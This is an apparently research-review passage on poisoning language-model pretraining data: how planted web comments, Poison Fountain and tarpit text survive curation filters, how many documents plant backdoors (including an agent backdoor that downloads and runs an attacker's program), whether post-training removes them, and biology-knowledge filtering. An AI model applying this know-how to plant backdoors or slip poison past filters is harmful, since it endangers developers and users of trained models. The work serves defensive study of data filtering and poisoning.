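In 2026 two research groups ran poisoned text through the curation pipelines behind well-known public datasets and measured how much of it got through. Their tests are more realistic than attacks on a single encoder, but they reveal less about the geometry of embeddings because these pipelines filter mostly with hand-written rules and word-based classifiers. The few results on filters built on neural text encoders come from tests of the FineWeb-Edu classifier and, in a third study, an NVIDIA quality classifier.

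### Comments planted on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment posted on someone else's web page is to end up in a language model's training data. Their attacker can automate posting but doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl and has no access to the developer's systems. The method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

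P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the stage before.

For the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they avoided posting on real websites. They took saved copies of the pages, replaced the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran Resiliparse, the tool that extracted text for Dolma 3 and DCLM. The extracted text still contained 71.9% of the planted comments. The third probability comes from Dolma 3's filters. Rules about web addresses, length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language check kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the fastText quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together these steps kept 5.5%. Document-level deduplication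 made no difference. The overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

The estimate is probably too high, because many comment sections don't accept comments from strangers. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had a form for posting without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the overall probability falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may block bots in ways that saved pages don't show.

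They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, the attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of the raw crawl and the other is a share of a finished dataset.

With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned versions. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The filters would have removed most of the rejected pages even without the poison, because they score whole pages and the text around a comment largely determines the result. On a page of 500 words, a 38-word comment supplies less than 8% of the words that fastText averages.

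This may also explain why the survival rate did not rise significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. In one example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

The filters do not distinguish a page's main text from its comments, so Graf and colleagues suggest identifying comments during extraction. A developer could remove all comments, filter them separately, or compare snapshots of a page to find comments added between crawls.

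Advertisements, which also place a stranger's text on many websites at once, did not work as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, three quarters of the slots contained advertisements in separate frames, whose contents cannot be accessed from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The test did not cover sponsored articles and other advertisements that a website's owner approves individually.

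### What rewriting removes

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which a model rewrote about 400 billion tokens of low-quality text in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and noise. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting by giving GPT-4o-mini poisoned pages that had passed all of Dolma 3's filters, with 257 to 310 pages for each type of poison. Three of the types include a trigger, a short string meant to activate the unwanted behaviour later.

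| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | the repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

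Rewriting therefore removed nearly all the triggers and random strings but left about two thirds of the biased claims. An instruction to preserve a page's information applies to false claims as well as true ones. Rewriting could also help false claims pass a later filter, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia style raises a page's score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

### Whether planted claims change a model

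To test whether comments that reach the training data affect models, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with small amounts of poison. The poison favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with biased answers, used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of an answer that differed only in which name they favoured. Models trained without poison assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version 52% to 55% of the time.

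The researchers then instruction-tuned each model, training it further on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the attacker's share before and after this step, when poison made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
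|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly worked. At the lowest dose, it affected larger models more, but they also trained on more of it because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The largest model's training data included about 520,000 poisoned tokens, and the smallest model's included about 26,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of poison.

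After tuning, little of the effect remained in the two largest models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, shifts of two or three points may be noise, especially as a hundred times more poison made almost no difference to the largest model. The results in the table are for poison formatted as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Without labels, the poison still shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning, but by −0.3 points after tuning.

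Even the lowest dose, 520,000 tokens, is large compared with what HalfLife suggests an attacker could achieve. It equals about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each, and at a success rate of 0.13% the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. The 250-document figure comes from a different kind of attack, so it doesn't show that 250 comments could change the claims a model generates about aircraft manufacturers.

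### Text made for crawlers to collect

HalfLife concerns text that an attacker might plant. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, instead tested material from tools that opponents of AI had already released.

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates new false or faulty text and code for every request. Website owners can send AI crawlers to it. Its creators say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of linked pages to waste its time. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on which words tended to follow the preceding ones in a sample text. Short phrases look normal, but the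 page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain strings of words, titles and links but no article.

The CISPA team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three annotators checked 322 of them for errors. They found at least one error in 68%, with similar rates for text (70%) and code (67%). Of the text documents, 63% contained broken logic, the most common fault, and 42% stated a false fact. One fluent sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

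The researchers then rebuilt three public text pipelines and measured how much of each kind of text the pipelines kept. For comparison, they added real web pages, documents from FineWeb, and 2,000 pages of technical documentation from open-source projects.

| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
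| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

None of these pipelines includes a neural sentence encoder, so the percentages are not direct evidence about hubs, shared directions or any other property of sentence embeddings. The FineWeb and C4 pipelines use rules, language classifiers and deduplication, and the DCLM pipeline adds a fastText quality classifier.

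FineWeb kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than of real English web pages, and C4 kept about the same share of each. Of the unfiltered pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33% and C4 kept 47%. Both pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of all the unfiltered pages, mainly because only 28% of those pages were in English.

### Rules that judge form

One rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, removed 97% of the Poison Fountain documents that were filtered out. Most of Poison Fountain's text is written as technical documentation (41 of 50 sampled documents), which is full of numbers and symbols. The rule removed an even larger share of real documentation. FineWeb kept 1.6% of Poison Fountain's technical documents and only 0.3% of the real ones. C4, which doesn't use the rule, kept about half of each.

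The rule does not protect against the same errors in another format. FineWeb kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text overall but only 1.6% of the technical documents. If the sample of 50 is representative, FineWeb kept roughly two thirds of the rest, such as the invented news stories. It also did not separate accurate documents from faulty ones. Of the 158 text documents that the annotators had checked, FineWeb kept 27, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors. Before filtering, the share was 70%, but the numbers are too small to show that filtering made the text worse.

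Page format also explains why only some tarpits pass the filters. The CISPA team found a home-made Markov tarpit on a blogger's website whose pages passed FineWeb 69% of the time and C4 64% of the time, ten times as often as pages from Nepenthes. They copied the tarpit's layout, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time.

| Page format | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline |
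|---|---|---|
| Copied layout | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| Paragraphs without final punctuation | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% |

The words were nonsense in every version, yet the share of pages FineWeb kept ranged from nearly all to none. C4 rejected about half of the original version for an unrelated reason. The sample text was nineteenth-century science, and its discussion of sexual selection triggered a list of forbidden words. The DCLM pipeline kept 4.4% of the version with shorter paragraphs and none of the others.

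The code test used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a dataset and model for programming, which also relies on rules and deduplication. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Errors were about as common in the poisoned code it kept (65%) as in the poisoned code it received (67%). The poisoned code was nearly always syntactically valid and referred to missing software packages less often than real code did, so checking for syntax errors or missing packages would not have identified it. The test assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 does not collect code from web pages.

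### How quality classifiers scored the same text

The study's clearest embedding-based result comes from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for documents from FineWeb. The CISPA team attributes this to the text's resemblance to technical documentation, since the classifier scores educational value. Its training did not require the score to reflect whether statements are true.

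Both averages are far below the threshold of 3, or 2.5 before rounding, so the classifier would reject the typical document of either kind. The averages don't show how many documents would pass. About 9% of FineWeb's tokens do, and if Poison Fountain's scores have a similar spread, the share for its text would be of the same order. *GneissWeb* describes a larger version of the dataset that lowers the threshold to 2 and retains 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. The Poison Fountain result is evidence that the classifier can't distinguish false text from ordinary web text, but not that it scores false text high enough to let much of it into FineWeb-Edu.

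DCLM's classifier, which averages word vectors, was more favourable to the poisoned text. When the researchers applied it directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the classifier, sets the threshold to keep the top 10% of documents. The classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles helpful answers, and technical documentation probably resembles them more than the average web page does.

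Yet the complete DCLM pipeline kept only 0.1% of the text, about one document out of 968. The pipeline applies its hand-written rules before the classifier, and the rule about letters removed almost everything the classifier would have accepted. The same happened to real technical documentation, of which the pipeline kept 0.2%. The low survival rate is therefore a side effect of a rule that filters out technical writing, and is not evidence that DCLM's classifier can recognise false text.

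The classifier's score could matter more in another pipeline. Su and colleagues found that the usual rules removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated high-quality, so they stopped applying those rules to high-scoring text. They scored every document with three classifiers, DCLM's and two that use the same sentence encoder as FineWeb-Edu's. Each classifier sorted the documents into 20 bands of equal size, and a document's final band was the highest of its three, so a document needs a high score from only one classifier to end up in a high band.

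The top two bands of each classifier contain 10% of the documents, the same share that DCLM's threshold keeps. If the scores carry over, about 40% of Poison Fountain's text documents would reach those bands and could avoid the rule that stopped them in the DCLM pipeline. Nobody has run this test, and the bands come from a different collection of web pages, so the true figure could be quite different.

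The CISPA team also ran poison from three published attacks through the filters, each alongside a clean version of the same material. Survival rates for the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned version sometimes had the higher rate. In one attack, a language model learns to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a trigger. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the harmful answers 0.93 on average and the refusals they replaced 0.95.

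### Gibberish and fluent falsehood

Other poison is much easier to filter. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed a way for dataset owners to find out whether someone has trained a model on their data. They optimised texts so that a model trained on them would give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appears in the data. This worked when the texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The texts are strings of unrelated words and word fragments, and an NVIDIA quality classifier built on DeBERTa, a neural text encoder, rated all of them low quality.

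This is the best evidence that an encoder-based filter can stop poisoned text, but the test was an easy one because Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the texts look natural. They acknowledge that future versions could be harder to detect. Ben-Tov and Sharif made their search-engine attacks more fluent while keeping most of their effect, so the same may be possible for poisoned training text. No one has tried to optimise a text both to teach a model a secret and to satisfy a quality classifier.

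Bouaziz and colleagues also recommend filtering by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary writing. They report an average of 8.6 for their poisoned texts but no figure for normal ones, which makes the result hard to interpret. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that only about 1% of Nepenthes's Markov pages passed a perplexity filter once the researchers had removed the HTML code. But Poison Fountain's false documentation had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 of real documents from FineWeb, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would favour it.

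Gibberish has unusual words or puts ordinary words in an unusual order, which a filter can detect without any information about the subject. A fluent falsehood may differ from a true sentence by only one name or number. To remove it, a filter would need the relevant facts or a way to check them. This may be difficult even for language models. When the CISPA team used six of them to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with the human annotators was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. The six included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none of the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

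DCLM's classifier, however, scored 90% of Iocaine's pages above its threshold, even though they consist of little but disconnected words. Word order hardly affects this classifier's scores, so a page can score well just by containing the right words. The complete pipeline still removed all of Iocaine's pages, because its language check rejected 94% of them and its rules rejected the rest.

The distinction also affects what an attacker can achieve. The secret responses in *Winter Soldier* required texts that were obviously not normal writing, and triggers and random strings rarely survived rewriting. Plain false claims are the most likely to pass every stage, but in Graf and colleagues' larger models, most of the claims' effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

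### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

The survival rates so far come from simulations. The CISPA team also looked for the tools' output in real datasets. They checked Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 for eight public websites that Reddit users had named as serving such material. The snapshots contained generated content from three of them.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
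|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made tarpit on a blog | 179 | 55 |

All three websites belong to the tools' developers. The researchers found one independent website that used Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it. Two more sites run by Iocaine's developer yielded 4,353 distinct documents, but the researchers left these out of the main count because no one on Reddit had mentioned the sites.

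The count for Poison Fountain may be too low, because its output contains no telltale phrase to search for. None of the errors that the annotators confirmed appeared more than once in the 2,000 documents. Exact deduplication removes most of the home-made tarpit's pages, because that tarpit reuses a small stock of them, but it removes only 16 of the 525 captures from the other two tools. Semantic deduplication might find Nepenthes pages that share a subject or style, but neither research group tested it.

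The researchers searched FineWeb, a finished training dataset, for Nepenthes pages. The version they examined includes crawls up to June 2025, too early to include Poison Fountain. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in four snapshots from 2025. The researchers searched the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had taken from two of those snapshots, which contained 36 of the 53 pages. One of the 36 was in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second. This is close to the 1.1 pages expected from the simulation, in which the rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. The language filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

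The match is some evidence that the rebuilt pipeline behaves like the real one. One page of nonsense in a dataset of this size is unlikely to harm a model. The CISPA team did not train any models, so the study doesn't show how Poison Fountain's text or code would affect one.

### Private pipelines

Both groups tested only published pipelines. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some idea of how much private filters can differ from published ones. The model's developer had a language model judge which web pages were worth keeping, then measured how well several classifiers predicted its decisions. The measure is the probability that a classifier scores a random page the judge would keep higher than a random page it would discard, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

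| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.595 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.664 |
| In-house, fastText | 0.850 |
| In-house, main version | 0.949 |

The comparison favours the in-house classifiers because they were trained on the same judge's labels, but it shows that the two public classifiers often disagree with this private one about which pages are good. The in-house fastText classifier has the same basic design as DCLM's and accounts for most of the improvement over it, so the choice of training labels evidently matters more than the architecture. A result such as the 42.6% for DCLM's classifier may therefore not apply even to a private classifier of the same type. The scores measure agreement about which pages are useful, not whether any of the four classifiers would detect a false statement.

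A private pipeline could be safer or less safe than the public ones. A company might block known sources of poison by address. This would stop the three websites found in Common Crawl, but not Poison Fountain text served through other people's websites. It might also remove comments during extraction or use a language model to check facts. But it might follow Su and colleagues in exempting high-scoring text from the rules that currently remove most of Poison Fountain's documentation. Companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep, so outsiders can't repeat the FineWeb search on their data.

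## Training experiments: what missed documents do to a model

Every filter misses some documents, and the harm they do depends on their content. A few hundred documents written for the purpose can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. A model seems to need far more text to learn a dangerous subject, so a filter can probably miss some of that text and still keep the model from learning it. In the poisoning experiments, researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so their results show what happens after a filter fails but don't measure how often filters fail.

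### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

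Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

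With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack always failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its charts show that the backdoor trigger started to work in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500. The attacks with 100 documents therefore fell just short. In this setting, a filter that removed half of 500 poisoned documents would not prevent the backdoor, but one that removed 60% of 250 would.

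Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on, not on their share of the data. The model needed more poisoned passages when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data also matters.

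The result also held for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results implies that an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the largest dataset than for the smallest. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

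These experiments have limits. Random tokens are among the easiest kinds of poison to filter out, as tests on Bouaziz and colleagues' texts showed, and a page that changes language halfway might fail a language check. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the data at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes further training runs with gibberish and language switching, but its scaling curves measure performance on clean text, so they don't show whether the number of documents needed for a backdoor stays constant.

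### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers train a model further after its main training, which gives them a second chance to remove the effects of documents a filter missed. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean web text, the backdoor weakened slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data, even though every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first.

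A more direct treatment worked better. Training Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. With a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. However, these examples trained the models against the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists can't choose examples this way, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training.

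Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already run a more realistic test in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then applied two standard steps for making a chatbot: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

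| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | gibberish after a trigger | persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | repeating the prompt, including private instructions, after a trigger | persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Jailbreaking | complying with harmful requests after a trigger | no measurable increase in unsafe answers |
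| Belief manipulation | favouring one product or a false fact, with no trigger | persisted |

The denial-of-service attack still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. It was no longer clearly effective at a tenth of that amount.

The difference may arise because safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training addresses a rare string followed by gibberish. This would also explain why Souly and colleagues' German questions worked so well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn the jailbreak. When the trigger appeared, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. A more capable model might have learned the intended behaviour, so this attack's failure is not strong evidence that safety training would stop it in general.

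The result for beliefs is also less settled than it looks in the table. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, instruction tuning removed most of the effect of biased product claims.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more dangerous backdoor can survive a full training process. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. This post-training used only clean data and included reinforcement learning.

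The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. The other stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a change log or a forum answer. The prose documents generally worked better after post-training, even though they contained no examples of the behaviour.

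They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the final success rates for the prose documents at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
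|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the harmful command. The backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, which taught them that format, and the later stages did little to remove it. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Over 32 independent attempts, a rate of 92.7% implies an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt.

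All three models trained on the same amount of poison, so the confounding factor in Graf and colleagues' results does not explain the increase with size. The attack still had some success on the largest model at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, although the attacks and measures of success differ.

Hu and colleagues added the documents to FineWeb after its filters had run. FineWeb's rules might have removed many of them, because many imitate technical writing, and the rules removed nearly all technical writing in the CISPA team's tests. An attacker could avoid removal by choosing another format.

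### A filter for dangerous knowledge

The best-documented attempt to remove a dangerous subject from training data relies mostly on a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Their filter has up to two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these terms from 15,231 scientific papers on relevant subjects. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the dataset without further checks.
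2. A classifier built on ModernBERT, a text encoder, scores the documents that the list has flagged. It divides a long document into pieces and removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold.

Only the second stage uses an encoder. The researchers retrained the entire encoder for this task, whereas the FineWeb-Edu classifier adds a scoring layer to an unchanged encoder, so findings about hubs and shared directions in general-purpose encoders may not apply here. Scoring each piece separately also prevents someone from hiding a harmful passage in a long, harmless document, a trick that can work on a classifier that averages over all the words.

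The researchers used these stages differently in two phases of training. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main phase, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions in the final phase. The strong filter uses the word list alone in both phases and removes every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter also uses the list alone in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. So the researchers used no encoder to filter the first 500 billion tokens for either of these models.

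On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the word list found 98.0% of the relevant documents, and 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. When the researchers added web pages, the figures were 98.2% and 44%. The web pages came from documents the list had already flagged, so this test could not reveal relevant pages the list had missed. A page that explains a dangerous procedure in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms, and neither test measures how often this happens. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They also give no comparable figures for the ModernBERT classifier.

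In samples of what the filter removed, many of the removals were mistakes. Even with the classifier, the weak filter deleted a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. These errors were partly due to a deliberately low threshold. The classifier removed any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

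Commercial developers have revealed much less about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025 several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they measured success.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons. The questions are meant to indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge while being harmless themselves.

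Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives an accuracy of 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers removed those 405 questions from their main test. In a second test, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

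The table gives the results for every combination of filters. General knowledge is the average of four standard benchmarks.

| Main phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
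| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All the filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. On multiple-choice questions they still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps partly because some questions can be answered by elimination. The models lost little general knowledge, even though the filters had also removed many harmless documents.

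Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subjects throughout 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores.

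Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the prompt included a summary of it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked against fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

The benefit may also be limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text. Those models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and were easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many sources. The models tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

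### How much harmful text a filter can miss

The ideal test would put known amounts of dangerous text back into the filtered data and measure how much the models learned. O'Brien and colleagues did not do this, but their comparison of filters comes close. In the final phase, the classifier restored almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The average of the two biology scores differed by only about one percentage point across the four combinations of filters. Either the restored documents were mostly harmless, as intended, or the models learned little from the harmful ones. We can't tell which, because nobody labelled the restored documents.

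A looser filter would be more informative. The researchers also trained a model with a classifier threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final phase. They released this model without reporting its scores, but anyone with enough computing power to run it could measure them.

The fine-tuning attack also provides indirect evidence, because it trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the text that the filter was meant to remove, equal to about 0.06% of their original training data. If the models resisted that much text in concentrated form, a few missed papers scattered among billions of web pages would probably teach them little. The evidence is only indirect because a model may learn differently from text mixed into its main training than from text added at the end.

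O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false information about biology, hoping to make the models more resistant. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit, and in several tests it raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better, and that errors introduced separately in each document did not add up to a coherent false belief. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, by contrast, all stated the same connection.

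### Poisoning the encoder behind a filter

An attacker can also affect a filter indirectly by poisoning the web data its encoder learns from, which may change the scores the encoder later gives. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this with CLIP in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Image datasets such as LAION-400M are published as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different image at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for 60 dollars. LAION's CLIP filter would not have caught the replacement images, because it had scored only the originals.

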